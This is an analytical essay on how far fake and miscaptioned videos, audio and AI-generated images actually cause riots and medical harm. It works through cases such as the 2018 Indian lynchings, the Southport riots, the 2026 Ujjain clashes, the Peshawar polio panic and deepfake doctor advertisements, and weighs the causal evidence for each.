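An explosion gives bystanders something to film and gives everybody something to talk about. A change in pension rules does neither. Posts with video will therefore get more shares than text posts even if video itself adds nothing:

```
              Dramatic event
              /            \
             v              v
   Post has a video --?--> More shares
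```

The arrow with the question mark is the effect of the format. A raw comparison of video posts with text posts combines it with the effect of the event. Suppose that posts about dramatic events get 30 shares each and posts about ordinary events get 10, whatever their format:

| Type of event | Posts with video | Text posts | Shares per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 800 | 200 | 30 |
| Ordinary | 200 | 800 | 10 |

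In this example, the average video post gets 26 shares and the average text post gets 14, so video seems to increase sharing by 86%, although its true effect is zero.

The same problem arises when the event is invented. It is easier to find old footage to attach to a made-up bombing than to a made-up tax reform. Drolsbach and colleagues adjusted for topic, tone and harmfulness, which should remove part of the bias. But a category such as "crime" includes both shoplifting and mass murder, so their estimate of 46% more reposts for video is probably still too high as an estimate of the format's effect.

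The bias is less predictable for still images, because people can add a stock photo to any story, as the student did with the ballot boxes. If they mostly do this for dull stories, a raw comparison could make images look less effective than they are.

### An experiment that would separate the event from the format

The clearest test of whether format affects sharing would randomly assign users of a live feed to receive the same claim as text, audio or video. Every group would learn of the same event, so differences in how dramatic the events were could not explain a difference in sharing. The text and audio would need to describe what the video shows, so that the versions differed only in format. Researchers would also need to test dozens of claims, given how much the three stories in India differed.

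A live feed matters because most experiments make participants look at each post. *The (Mis)Information Game*, a social media simulator, lets researchers control the posts and sources people see, but participants know they are in a study. Their answers are still informative, because Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020) found in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys* that stated willingness to share articles correlated with actual sharing on Twitter. A correlation can show which articles people prefer to share, but not how often they actually share them or how long they wait before doing so.

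To separate the effect of people's choices from that of the ranking system, a platform could first show every version at the same position in the feed and compare shares per view. It could then rank the posts normally and measure how much the difference between versions changed. It could also use timestamps to check whether video reached its thousandth share sooner or had a shorter half-life. The platform would have to assign whole groups of connected users to the same version, because otherwise someone in the video group could pass the clip to a friend in the text group.

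An experiment needs more viewers to detect a smaller effect. If 2% of viewers share the text version, it needs about 80,000 viewers per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.2%, roughly the increase that a modest rise in belief might produce. It needs only about 4,400 per format to detect a 46% rise, to about 2.9%. Assigning users in groups would increase both numbers, but a large platform could reach that many viewers within hours.

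The harder problem is ethical, since researchers should not release new falsehoods into a live feed. They could use true claims, but the format may affect true and false stories differently. A platform could instead replace misleading videos already in circulation with written descriptions for a random group of users.

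## Fake recordings and civil unrest

When violence follows a false post, it is easy to conclude that the post caused it. But a fake may also spread because people are already angry, or appear only after the fighting has begun. Four questions help to test a claim that a fake caused violence:

1. Did it circulate before the violence?
2. Did the people who took part see or hear it?
3. Did they act on it?
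4. Would the violence have happened anyway?

The first question can usually be answered from the timestamps on posts. Answering the second and third requires evidence about the people involved, such as the messages on their phones, what they shouted or what they later told a court. View counts are weak evidence because the viewers may live in another country.

The fourth question is the hardest because investigators can't observe the same day without the fake and can only compare it with similar situations. Suppose that crowds turn violent at 30% of disputed demolitions when no fake circulates, and at 40% of otherwise similar ones when a fake does. Fakes then account for a quarter of the riots that follow them, since (40 − 30) / 40 = 0.25. In the other three-quarters, people may have believed the fake but would have rioted without it.

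A fake can also change whom a crowd attacks without changing whether it attacks anybody. The best-known cases are:

| Case | What people blamed | Harm | Who blamed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2018 | Kidnapping rumors and miscaptioned clips on WhatsApp | More than 20 killings | Police and the national government |
| Near Damascus, April and May 2025 | Voice recording falsely attributed to a Druze cleric | More than 100 deaths | Syria's interior ministry |
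| Greater Jakarta, August 2025 | Altered video of the finance minister | Her house looted | Press reports and commentators |
| England, July and August 2024 | False name for a murderer, mostly in text | Riots in many towns | Ministers and members of Parliament |
| Ujjain, India, September 2026 | AI-made images and videos, and a false claim about a mosque | Six police officers injured | Police |
| France, October 2026 | AI-generated images | Nearly 2,400 arrests, nearly 1,000 police injured | President Macron, though not as the cause of the riots |

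### Kidnapping rumors in India

IndiaSpend, an Indian data journalism site, counted 69 mob attacks over rumors of child kidnapping between January 2017 and early July 2018. The attacks killed 33 people. Many of the rumors spread on WhatsApp as text, voice notes, pictures and video.

One widely forwarded clip seemed to show two men on a motorbike snatching a boy from the street. It came from a child-safety film that campaigners had staged in Karachi, Pakistan. In the full film, the men bring the boy back, and a message tells parents how quickly a child can disappear. Somebody had cut the ending, and the rest circulated with captions describing it as a real kidnapping in India. Other messages used pictures of dead children lying in rows, captioned as victims of kidnappers who had killed them for their organs. The children had died in a 2013 chemical attack in Syria.

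Individual items like these are hard to link to particular killings. On July 1, 2018, a crowd in Rainpada, a village in the state of Maharashtra, beat five men from a nomadic community to death after one of them spoke to a child. Rumors about kidnappers had already reached the area, and they are the obvious reason people saw a stranger talking to a child as a threat. But villagers had heard the same story in several forms, including from each other, so nobody can tell whether the attack would have happened without a video.

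A killing twelve days later is easier to trace to a particular clip. A group of friends was visiting Bidar district, in the southern state of Karnataka, when one of them offered chocolate to schoolchildren. Suspicious residents confronted the visitors, and somebody filmed the argument. The friends drove off, but the clip reached a WhatsApp group in Murki, a village further along the road, with a warning that kidnappers were coming in a red car. People in Murki blocked the road, the car crashed, and a crowd killed one of the passengers, a software engineer named Mohammed Azam.

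The answer to the first three questions is yes here. The message arrived before the attack, people in Murki saw it, and they stopped the car it described. Without it, they would have had no reason to stop that car. The video was genuine and less than a day old. Only the words sent with it were false, so a more sophisticated fake would have made no difference.

The Bidar killing is strong evidence that a false message can lead to a death. It is weak evidence that the message has to include a video, because a typed warning or a phone call that mentioned the red car could have had the same result. The earlier rumors also mattered, because a crowd that had never heard of child kidnappers would have had little reason to attack a man for handing out chocolate.

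### Similar attacks without a fake

In late April 2025, a recording of a man insulting the Prophet Muhammad spread on Syrian social media. People who shared it attributed it to a cleric from the Druze religious minority. The cleric denied that the voice was his, and the interior ministry said its initial findings were consistent with his denial. On the night of April 28, gunmen attacked Jaramana, a mainly Druze suburb of Damascus. Over the next few days, the fighting spread to another suburb, Ashrafiyat Sahnaya, and to the southern province of Sweida. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Britain, counted more than 100 deaths.

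The recording circulated before the fighting, and angry crowds demanded punishment for the insult, so many people had at least heard about the recording, though they may not have listened to it. A rumor that a named cleric had insulted the Prophet could have caused similar anger without any audio. The recording probably made the rumor harder to dismiss, but few listeners would have known the cleric's real voice. Anybody can make this kind of fake without AI by recording an insult and attributing it to someone else.

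Other events in Syria that year help answer the fourth question. In March, fighters had killed hundreds of civilians from another minority, the Alawites, on the coast. Druze militias were already reluctant to hand their weapons to the new government. In July, much deadlier fighting broke out in Sweida after a series of kidnappings between Druze and Bedouin groups. It killed more than 1,000 people and started without a fake recording. The conflict did not depend on the April recording, though the recording may well have determined when and where the fighting near Damascus began.

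In Indonesia, looters broke into the house of the finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, in the early hours of August 31, 2025. Earlier that month, a video had spread in which she seemed to call teachers a burden on the state. In the real speech, she asked whether the state should cover all of teachers' pay or whether the public should contribute. On August 19, she said the clip was a deepfake combined with an incomplete excerpt from the speech.

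The video therefore circulated well before the looting, and some of the looters had probably seen it. But protests also began during those twelve days, on August 25, over a generous housing allowance for members of parliament. They became far more violent after a police vehicle ran over and killed Affan Kurniawan, a young motorcycle taxi driver, on August 28. Around the time looters entered Sri Mulyani's house, crowds also looted the homes of several members of parliament. One of them, Ahmad Sahroni, had angered people with a genuine insult, calling those who wanted to dissolve parliament the stupidest people in the world.

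Looters would very likely have targeted politicians' homes without the fake video, though it is less clear whether they would have chosen Sri Mulyani's. The video may have made her a target, but she was also the minister responsible for taxes and spending when people were angry about both. The dates alone are not enough to separate these explanations, but evidence from the looters could help.

### A false name that spread as text

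The riots in England in the summer of 2024 show that misinformation can contribute to unrest without a fake recording. On July 29, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, near Liverpool. Within hours, posts on X gave him a false, Arabic-sounding name and described him as an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. Channel3Now, a website that looked like a news outlet, also published the name. Marc Owen Jones, who researches disinformation, found that posts claiming or speculating that the attacker was Muslim, a migrant, a refugee or foreign had at least 27 million impressions by the next day.

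That evening, after the false name had circulated, a crowd attacked the mosque in Southport and injured more than 50 police officers. The choice of a mosque makes sense only if people in the crowd believed, or wanted to believe, that the attacker was Muslim. He was born in Cardiff to Rwandan parents, and his family was Christian.

The false name is a less convincing explanation for the later riots. On August 1, a judge allowed the press to publish the attacker's real name, Axel Rudakubana. The riots were most widespread over the following days, when crowds attacked hotels that housed asylum seekers in Rotherham and Tamworth. Some rioters may have missed the news or refused to believe it. But many were probably angry about immigration in general and would have rioted even if they knew the attacker was British.

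AI-generated pictures of threatening Muslim men also circulated during the riots, and people shared the false name in screenshots. But the claim itself was a name and a short biography, which need no picture. Fact-checkers who watched only for false images and recordings could therefore have missed the claim that mattered most in Southport. The case doesn't show that text is as dangerous as video, because nobody can know what would have happened if the same lie had spread as a video.

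### A real demolition in Ujjain

Ujjain, a city in central India, is widening a road for Simhastha 2028, a Hindu pilgrimage festival. The route crosses part of a mosque, the Shahi Masjid. Officials said that part measures about nine feet by four, according to Mehta (2026) in *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive; 10 Booked, 2,500 Police Deployed*. They also said the mosque's committee had agreed to its removal, according to a 2026 report in the Hindi newspaper Jagran on the police cases over misleading posts.

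Police blamed the clashes that followed on AI-made images and videos, and on posts that falsely claimed the authorities would demolish the whole mosque. Some of the posts compared the work to the destruction of the Babri Masjid, a mosque in Ayodhya that a Hindu crowd tore down in 1992. Nai Dunia's *उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव* (2026) gives the police version of events:

- **Sunday, September 27:** An Instagram post asked people to gather at a square in the city. Another account's video called on them to come to the mosque at 2 a.m. People began to gather at the mosque that night.
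- **Monday, September 28:** At about 8 a.m., news spread that the work was starting, and the crowd grew. A man posted a video on Instagram saying that police had arrived with an excavator and that everybody should come quickly. People pushed through the barricades, and some threw stones.
- **Tuesday, September 29:** The demolition continued, and police stopped people from moving around within 500 meters of the mosque.

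Six officers were hurt on Monday, and police used tear gas and canes against the crowd. By Tuesday, police had opened eight cases against more than 30 people and separately accused four young men over false posts.

This timeline supports part of the police account, because calls to gather came before the clashes and people did gather. But the posts police described in most detail called for action over a demolition that was really taking place, so someone who rushed to the mosque after hearing that work had begun was responding to accurate news. Police also said some accounts had posted invented scenes made with AI, but neither Jagran nor Nai Dunia connects those videos to anyone who threw stones.

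The demolition itself is an obvious alternative cause. According to The New Indian Express' *Madhya Pradesh* (2026), people had spent the night at the site to oppose the removal of the affected part. Mehta reports that a large group of women came later on Monday to demand that the work stop. The mosque's committee had agreed, but not necessarily everyone who prayed there.

The false claim that the authorities would demolish the whole mosque could still have made the clashes worse, because some people might accept the loss of a small part of a building but fight to save the rest. If so, the exaggeration probably mattered more than the technology, since a single sentence is enough to make the claim. An AI-made picture of the mosque in ruins might make the claim more vivid, but the real scaffolding, barricades and rows of police would also have made it believable.

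### AI-generated protests that never happened

Four days before the clashes in Ujjain, Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) reported on TikTok videos of large demonstrations that never took place. Wannenmacher's *KI-Videos auf TikTok* (2026) summarizes the investigation for Mimikama, an Austrian fact-checking site. The videos supposedly showed protests in Germany, France, Italy, Ireland, Portugal and the United Kingdom. They had appeared over the previous four months, and some had more than 300,000 views.

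Most of the videos followed the same pattern. Thousands of people waved flags while a reporter spoke into a microphone with a real broadcaster's logo. The crowd was angry about the state of the country but made no specific demands. The videos ended with a request for viewers to comment, for example by naming the city they were watching from. In one Portuguese video, the reporter's microphone carried the logo of RTP, the public broadcaster, but RTP told Euronews that she did not work there. The video also showed a building where the river Tagus should be, a mistake that only someone who knew Lisbon would notice.

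TikTok had labeled the videos as AI-generated. Wannenmacher points out that the label only partly solves the problem, because a viewer may still conclude that the protest was real and that somebody used AI to illustrate it.

Several of the German videos contained slogans supporting the far-right party AfD, and videos from other countries named other parties. Euronews found no evidence that any party had made them, and the creators remain unknown. Money is a plausible motive. Maldita.es' *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026), an earlier investigation by a Spanish fact-checking organization, tracked 550 accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI-generated protest videos about 18 countries, with more than 89 million views in total, or about 15,000 per video. Some owners sold their accounts once they had enough followers, while others earned money directly through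 TikTok's payments to creators, so they could benefit from comments even if the commenters never joined a protest.

Such videos could still make unrest more likely. Many people will join a protest only if they expect plenty of others to be there, because a large crowd is safer and more likely to succeed. A video of a fake crowd could convince them that thousands already share their anger. This would work best when there is a real protest to join. Jones (2025), in *Unrelated and AI-generated images used to suggest far-right protests are spreading*, describes posts that exaggerated a real series of anti-immigration rallies in Europe in the previous year. Some used AI-generated images, and others used genuine pictures of unrelated events.

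A campaign in Moldova came closer to testing whether fake videos can cause unrest, because it called for protests on a specific date. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes at least 25 TikTok accounts that posted AI-generated protest scenes from late February and urged Moldovans to demonstrate against the government on March 25. Local influencers with large followings repeated the call. Some videos had hundreds of thousands of views, in a country of fewer than three million people. One new account that posted only about the protest got more than 140,000 views in a week.

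Nobody protested on March 25, although many people had seen the videos beforehand. There are several possible reasons. Police and journalists had already exposed the network, some of the posts had disappeared from TikTok, and some views may have come from abroad. No organization had registered a protest, so anyone tempted to go had little reason to expect others to be there. DFRLab suggests that the date may have been a test of how many people the network could mobilize.

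The failed campaign helps correct a bias in how people learn about fakes, though one failure does not prove that AI-generated calls to protest never work. Journalists have good reason to investigate the posts that came before a riot, but they seldom investigate posts that were not followed by violence. Somebody who studied only Bidar, Damascus and Southport would miss the failures and overestimate how often a fake leads to violence.

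### Fakes that came after the riots in France

On October 17, 2026, about 550,000 people across France protested over living costs and school conditions, by the authorities' count. Masked groups set fires, attacked public buildings and looted hundreds of businesses (Corbet and Turnbull, *French police arrest 1,800 after violent clashes and looting mar protests*, 2026). A fire that officials described as deliberate destroyed the roof of the city hall in Limoges. One person died of a heart attack, and prosecutors in Paris opened an investigation. The interior ministry later raised its counts to nearly 2,400 arrests and nearly 1,000 injured police (AFP, *Nearly 2,400 arrested, 1,000 police wounded in France unrest*, 2026).

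The best-known fakes about these riots were about events that had supposedly just happened, so they could not have started the riots. In *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, Lee and Summers checked several for the Australian news agency AAP. An AI-generated video of "illegal migrants" hanging Palestinian and Jordanian flags on the Eiffel Tower had more than six million views on X. Real videos with false captions also circulated. One, supposedly of looters in France, showed thieves emptying a Nike store in Los Angeles in 2023. Another, supposedly of people selling looted goods on the street, came from Madrid, and the original was posted on October 12, five days before the riots.

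On the evening of October 17, Dominique Rizet, a police affairs consultant for the news channel BFMTV, said on air that he had just read a police message about an attack on a couple in their eighties. According to the message, the attackers had robbed them and left them almost naked in the Place de la République in Paris. The next day, an account on X posted a false picture of the couple. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found a digital watermark in the picture, and an OpenAI detection tool identified the picture as made with OpenAI's own software.

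The attack remained unconfirmed, so the story may have been true even though the picture was fake. Rizet had already given the story a large audience without a picture, and the image then made the attack look documented. Such an image affects what people believe about a riot afterward, which is a different harm from starting one. A false picture of migrants on the Eiffel Tower could still lead to violence later if people took revenge on migrants for something they had not done.

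AI-generated videos of protests in France existed before October, since France was one of the six countries in the Euronews investigation. They fit the first question better than the Eiffel Tower video does, but they are unlikely to have caused the October riots. Unlike the AI-generated crowds, the real protests had organizers, a date and specific demands. People also knew without seeing a fake video that food and fuel had become expensive.

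On October 21, President Emmanuel Macron complained about AI-generated images of "scenes that never actually happened in France". ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026) quotes him as saying that foreign manipulation had come "in the aftermath" of the looting. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Krise in Frankreich* (2026) reports that he saw no direct foreign interference in the riots themselves. He was objecting to foreign leaders who blamed migrants and Islamists, as US President Donald Trump had done without evidence. Some later accounts wrongly treat his complaint as a claim that AI had caused the riots.

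Macron was right that such images existed, since fact-checkers had found several. But ABC News notes that he did not say which ones he meant or how he knew they were false. The anonymous newsletter Popular AI (2026) argues in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* that such a vague accusation is hard to check and can also cast doubt on genuine footage.

### What officials gain by blaming a fake

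Officials whose own decisions might have contributed to violence can conveniently blame a fake. In Ujjain, the authorities chose to demolish part of a mosque, and police used tear gas on the people who objected. If the crowd understood what was happening and opposed it, the authorities have to explain why they went ahead, whereas if AI-made videos deceived the crowd, the main lesson is that people should not believe what they see on Instagram. The district's police chief also blamed people from outside the area, and said that officers had detained some of them the night before. Both explanations attribute the violence to something other than the demolition.

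India's national government had a similar interest in July 2018, when it told WhatsApp to stop the spread of messages that were inciting mobs and said the company could not escape responsibility. The demand was reasonable, since the Bidar killing shows how a message could send a mob after an innocent man. But it also drew attention to an American company and away from the local police, who had often arrived too late or with too few officers. In Syria, the interior ministry's emphasis on the recording suited a government that Druze leaders accused of failing to control its own gunmen.

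Officials who have an interest in blaming unrest on a fake can still be right. Police in Ujjain, for example, may be right that some people came because they thought the whole mosque was in danger. Critics of the authorities have their own interest in treating every false post as a side issue. An official's claim should be judged by whether the official names the post, says when it appeared and gives evidence that it reached the people who took part.

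The Ujjain police are well placed to do this. By Monday evening, they had detained 15 people and were studying online posts, security camera footage and drone recordings, according to Outlook India's *Ujjain Police Begin Crackdown On Social Media Creators After Shahi Masjid Clashes* (2026). If the courts allow them to examine the suspects' phones, they could find out whether each person received an AI-made video, and whether it arrived before or after the true news that the work had begun. They could then compare people who threw stones with others in the same crowd who did not. If both groups had seen the same videos, the videos would poorly explain who turned violent, although they might still help explain why the crowd was there.

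## False videos and medical harm

A false video about medicine can injure somebody only if people see it or hear about it, believe at least part of it, and make a different decision because of it, such as refusing a vaccine, stopping a medicine or taking a harmful product. That decision then has to make somebody ill.

A view count alone is a poor measure of the harm a false medical video did, because most viewers don't believe the video, don't act on it, or act on it without becoming seriously ill. Suppose a million people watch a video that calls a common medicine dangerous. If 10% believe it, 2% of the believers stop taking the medicine, and 5% of those who stop become seriously ill, the video injures 100 people. Halving each percentage reduces the number to about 12.

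Experiments such as the one on the flu vaccine measure belief and stop there. Real cases can show more, although none of the best-known ones has good evidence for every step:

| Case | Exposure | Belief | Changed decision | Illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Carmen de Bolívar, 2014 | Videos and heavy news coverage, not counted separately | Confidence in the vaccine fell | Vaccination coverage collapsed | Too early to measure |
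| Peshawar, 2019 | Hundreds of thousands of views | Mass panic | Hundreds of thousands of refusals | Polio cases rose, for several reasons |
| COVID-19 videos, 2020 | Millions of views | Effect unknown | Effect unknown | Effect unknown |
| Deepfake doctors, 2024 to 2026 | No overall count | Individual reports | Some people lost money | No documented patient |

Even where a step is well documented, something other than the video may have caused it, so the four questions about riots apply here too.

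### The panic in Peshawar

In 2019, polio was still circulating in Pakistan, and many people in the northwestern province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa distrusted the vaccine. Some clerics and militants claimed that it sterilized children. The CIA had added to this distrust in 2011 by staging a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover for its search for Osama bin Laden.

On April 22, vaccinators began a new round of door-to-door visits in Peshawar, the provincial capital. Several pupils from Mashokhel, a suburb, went to hospital complaining of a reaction to the vaccine. In *Panic in Peshawar*, Parveen (2019) reports a hospital doctor's account that one of about 60 children had vomited and one had stomach pain. The rumor may therefore have started with real symptoms. According to RFE/RL's *Mass Panic, Propaganda, And Mobs*, health officials had added vitamin A to the drops for malnourished children,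 and it can cause both symptoms on an empty stomach.

Investigators traced the false stories to two schools that had repeatedly refused to let health workers vaccinate their pupils, according to Dawn's *Dreadful rumours stoke hostility to polio eradication campaign*. The best-known video shows Nazar Muhammad, a private school teacher, in a hospital with a group of children. He says expired vaccine has made children ill, then tells the group to pretend to be asleep. In a second video, he tells reporters outside the hospital that some children have died, although none had.

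Clerics broadcast warnings from mosque loudspeakers, and parents rushed their children to hospital. First Draft's *Vaccine case study* puts the number of children at 25,000 on the first day and 45,000 by the end of the week. The Express Tribune reports that an official inquiry counted at least 40,000 and found that the vaccine had harmed none of them. A crowd of several hundred burned down the clinic in Mashokhel. The staff hid in a government school, according to Naya Daur (2019).

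Over the next three days, gunmen in other districts killed two police officers guarding vaccination teams and a female polio worker. The government suspended the national campaign on April 27. The video probably did not cause these deaths, because militants had been murdering polio workers for years. DFRLab's *Killer content* cites an estimate of 95 killed since 2012.

### What the parents had seen or heard

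First Draft counted 990,493 interactions within 24 hours on public Facebook posts that shared the videos, including posts that debunked them. On Twitter, the ruling party's national account reposted one of Muhammad's videos to expose it as staged, and got 1,400 retweets. Some people presumably learned of the rumor from a post that called it false.

Several other videos circulated. In one, a man said the vaccine had killed his four children, and DFRLab found that the video had more than 856,000 views. Another, with more than 280,000 views, claimed that over 70 children had died that day, but its footage came from a 2017 television report. The Peshawar videos included both staged scenes and miscaptioned media.

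Many parents may have acted without watching any of the videos. Riaz Khan, a father of vaccinated children, told RFE/RL that friends had phoned him at work to say children had died. He was too frightened to wonder whether it was true, and took his children to hospital. Other parents had heard an announcement. The inquiry also blamed two unqualified healers, who spread the rumor, and ambulance sirens, which added to the panic.

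The role of the staged videos is also uncertain, because pupils were already in hospital when the videos appeared. The earliest tweet First Draft found about the rumor was posted at 1:16 p.m. local time and got only three retweets. The rumor may have spread earlier on WhatsApp, where researchers could not follow it. First Draft concludes that nobody can directly link the online posts to the panic, although it judges that images and videos did the most to stir people into action.

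The video was probably one of several causes that strengthened one another. A loudspeaker warning would have frightened people who already distrusted the vaccine, and a video of children lying in hospital beds would have seemed to confirm the warning. But the phone call to Khan shows that a spoken claim could be enough by itself.

### Polio after the panic

The evidence that people changed their decisions is much stronger. Newsweek Pakistan (2019) reports that parents in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa refused the vaccine 694,984 times in April, which was 64% of the refusals reported there in 2019. In Nowshera district, refusals rose from 256 in March to 88,000 in April. The News International's *Anti-vaccination propaganda* reports that 1.1 million of the 1.6 million children targeted in Peshawar went without the vaccine, though some missed it because the campaign was disrupted.

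The effects lasted beyond April. Outside experts advising the polio program reported in *Meeting of the Technical Advisory Group (TAG) on Polio Eradication in Pakistan* (2019) that the April campaign had missed more children than any before it, and that coverage was still getting worse in June. By July, some parents were marking their children's fingers with the kind of pen vaccinators used, so the children would appear vaccinated.

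Pakistan had 147 cases of wild polio in 2019, compared with 12 in 2018. Polio officers in the field blamed the increase on the video, according to ReliefWeb (2019). The dates suggest a more complicated explanation. These figures come from the Government of Pakistan's *Pakistan Polio Eradication Programme Update* (2019), with the sewage results converted into percentages:

| Period | Polio cases | Sewage samples containing the virus |
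|---|---|---|
| January to March 2018 | 1 | 13% |
| April to June 2018 | 2 | 13% |
| July to September 2018 | 4 | 26% |
| October to December 2018 | 5 | 29% |
| January to March 2019 | 6 | 44% |
| April to June 2019 | 38 | 42% |
| July to September 24, 2019 | 22 | 47% |

Polio was already spreading widely when Muhammad made his videos, so the jump in cases during the quarter of the panic doesn't show that the videos caused the outbreak. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so sewage can reveal an outbreak before many children fall ill. The share of sewage samples with the virus more than tripled before April 2019 and changed little afterward.

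The missed vaccinations could still have made the outbreak worse. *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (Hsu, Shafiq-ur-Rehman and colleagues, 2020) reports that 103 of the 147 cases occurred in the second half of the year, when children who missed their drops in April would have been at risk. Officials attributed four cases that summer to parents' refusals, although some of those parents may have been refusing before April.

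Refusal cannot directly explain most cases. Of 219 patients from January 2019 to September 2020, 153 (70%) had received at least four doses and only 33 (15%) had received none. The 70% may be too high, because a parent who had faked a finger mark might also lie about doses. Refusal may also have contributed indirectly, if some patients who had received doses caught the virus from children whose parents refused the vaccine.

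The Independent Monitoring Board of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, in *The Art of Survival* (2019), lists misinformation fourth among five reasons for the crisis. The first three are overconfidence, neglect of angry communities, and political and organizational conflict, and the fifth is boycotts by communities seeking political concessions. In the Government of Pakistan's presentation, vaccinators complained that constant visits were making families more likely to refuse.

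No study seems to have estimated how many cases the April panic caused. Researchers could try comparing later cases in districts that had similar sewage results in early 2019 but different numbers of refusals in April. The panic probably caused some children to be paralyzed, but most of the rise from 12 cases to 147 may have other causes.

### Fainting girls in El Carmen de Bolívar

Videos from El Carmen de Bolívar, a town in northern Colombia, showed girls who were genuinely ill. In 2014, the girls had headaches, tingling and shortness of breath, and some fainted. They had received a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. More than 500 girls eventually reported symptoms.

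Colombia's National Institute of Health found no link to the vaccine. Researchers describe the outbreak as mass psychogenic illness, in which real symptoms spread through a group without an infection or poison causing them. Clips of girls fainting or arriving at hospital circulated online and on television. The footage was genuine, but the claim that the vaccine had caused the symptoms was false.

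National coverage then collapsed. *A Framework for Cervical Cancer Elimination in Low-and-Middle-Income Countries* reports that 94.8% of eligible girls had received a first dose by 2014, but only 14% in 2016. Coverage rose to 34% in 2019 and, according to *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries*, to 60% in 2024. In El Carmen, all 4,198 eligible girls had received the vaccine before the crisis.

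The national figures show that behavior changed on a huge scale, but they don't isolate the effect of the videos from at least three other influences. The first is news coverage. *Reduction in Vaccine HPV Type Infections in a Young Women Group* attributes the decline to news and social media together. Television stations broadcast footage of the girls, so a parent could see the same scene without using social media.

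A similar scare in the Brazilian state of Acre suggests that news reports can cause much of the harm. *HPV Vaccines*, a review of common myths, attributes new reports of illness there and a large drop in vaccination mainly to local news coverage. But videos may also have circulated in Acre, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of news.

The second influence is how people in authority responded. President Juan Manuel Santos publicly suggested that the girls' illness was collective suggestion. Investigators later reached much the same conclusion, but some families took his remark to mean that their daughters were pretending. Meanwhile, activists were blaming the vaccine. According to *Prevention and control of HPV infection and HPV-related cancers in Colombia*, a leader of the anti-vaccine movement asked a hospital doctor to change two girls' diagnoses to fainting caused by the vaccine.

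The third is access, because the crisis led to the end of vaccination programs in schools, where most girls had received their doses. Some parents who would have signed a school consent form probably never made a separate trip to a clinic, so part of the fall from 94.8% to 14% reflects inconvenience rather than a change in belief.

The videos could also have spread the illness more directly, without first changing anyone's decisions. Mass psychogenic illness tends to spread when people see others with symptoms, so a frightened girl might faint after watching a clip of another girl fainting. This is plausible, but the girls also saw one another at school, and the first cases appeared before the outbreak became national news.

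Any effect on cancer will take decades to appear, because cervical cancer usually develops long after infection. Colombia has 13.7 new cases per 100,000 women each year, or about 960 per 100,000 women over 70 years. The two most dangerous HPV types covered by the vaccine cause about 70% of cervical cancers. A rough calculation suggests that if 100,000 girls never get the vaccine, roughly 670 of them could develop a cancer that it would have prevented. The real number will be lower if they get vaccinated later or if screening finds the disease early.

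### The COVID-19 videos of 2020

Two videos from the first year of the pandemic had far larger audiences than the Peshawar videos. *Plandemic*, a 26-minute film, appeared on May 4, 2020. In it, Judy Mikovits, a former virus researcher, claimed that wearing a mask activates the virus. News organizations estimated that the film got more than eight million views on the major platforms in just over a week. Facebook and YouTube began removing it within days, but users kept uploading new copies.

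The second video spread faster. On July 27, a group called America's Frontline Doctors held a press event in Washington, where Stella Immanuel, a doctor from Houston, said that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, cured COVID-19 and that people did not need masks. The website Breitbart streamed the event on Facebook, which removed the video later that day, after it had about 14 million views. President Trump also shared clips on Twitter. The video may have spread so fast more because large accounts posted it than because it was a video.

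View counts also exaggerate how many people heard the argument. Facebook counted a view after three seconds, so someone who scrolled slowly past *Plandemic* could add to the total without hearing any of its claims. Someone who watched several copies could be counted more than once.

Both videos showed real people making false claims, so neither needed editing or AI to mislead people. The speakers at the press event wore white coats, which probably made them more convincing and which a transcript would not have shown.

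No published study seems to show that either video changed what people did. US prescriptions of hydroxychloroquine rose sharply in March 2020, after Trump and others had promoted the drug, but that was four months before the press event. To measure the effect of the July video, researchers would have to compare prescriptions before and after July 27 and account for the trials that had already found no benefit.

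The evidence is fuller for one death that March. An Arizona man died after he and his wife swallowed an aquarium treatment containing chloroquine phosphate, a related chemical. His wife survived and told reporters that they had heard Trump promote chloroquine on television. Her account covers what they heard, what they believed and why they took the chemical, and doctors documented the poisoning. But it is one survivor's explanation of one death, and the broadcast was genuine.

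### Deepfake doctors selling remedies

In May 2026, a Facebook advertisement in New Zealand showed a fake interview between the television journalist Mike McRoberts and Divya Perumal, an eye surgeon. In it, Perumal appeared to describe a treatment that could reverse glaucoma, cataracts and dementia, and to say that the medical industry was hiding the truth. The treatment was also made up, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026).

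To make such an advertisement, a scammer collects footage of a doctor from conference talks or interviews, clones the voice and generates a matching face. The scammer then pays a platform to show the video to people likely to buy the product. This takes little money or skill. The seller also benefits from the reputation of a real specialist, which viewers can look up and find to be excellent.

Fake videos of doctors promoting treatments were already common in 2024. Videos of Hilary Jones, a British television doctor, promoted supposed cures for high blood pressure, and one of Jonathan Shaw, an Australian diabetes specialist, promoted a supplement and disparaged metformin, a standard diabetes medicine. The Shaw video is more worrying than one that only promotes a useless product, because a patient who believed it might stop a treatment that worked.

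By August 2026, two Belgian university hospitals had warned about fake videos of their doctors. CaraComp's *That Doctor Selling You a Miracle Pill Online?* (2026) reports that a relative of one physician believed such a video. This evidence is anecdotal, and CaraComp has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells face-comparison software.

Other accounts use doctors who do not exist. allAfrica's *The Algorithm Will See You Now* (2026) describes an apparently AI-generated doctor on TikTok in Kenya who recommended herbal supplements for polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal condition. The writer noticed odd shadows and unnatural movements.

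Nobody knows how many people have seen these videos. The best figure comes from Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), which identified 232 Facebook accounts that publish AI-generated health content in English and Spanish, often to sell supplements or guides. They have 81.5 million followers in total, an average of about 350,000 per account. That total counts people once for each account they follow, and includes many who never see a given post. It also leaves out people who see only paid advertisements.

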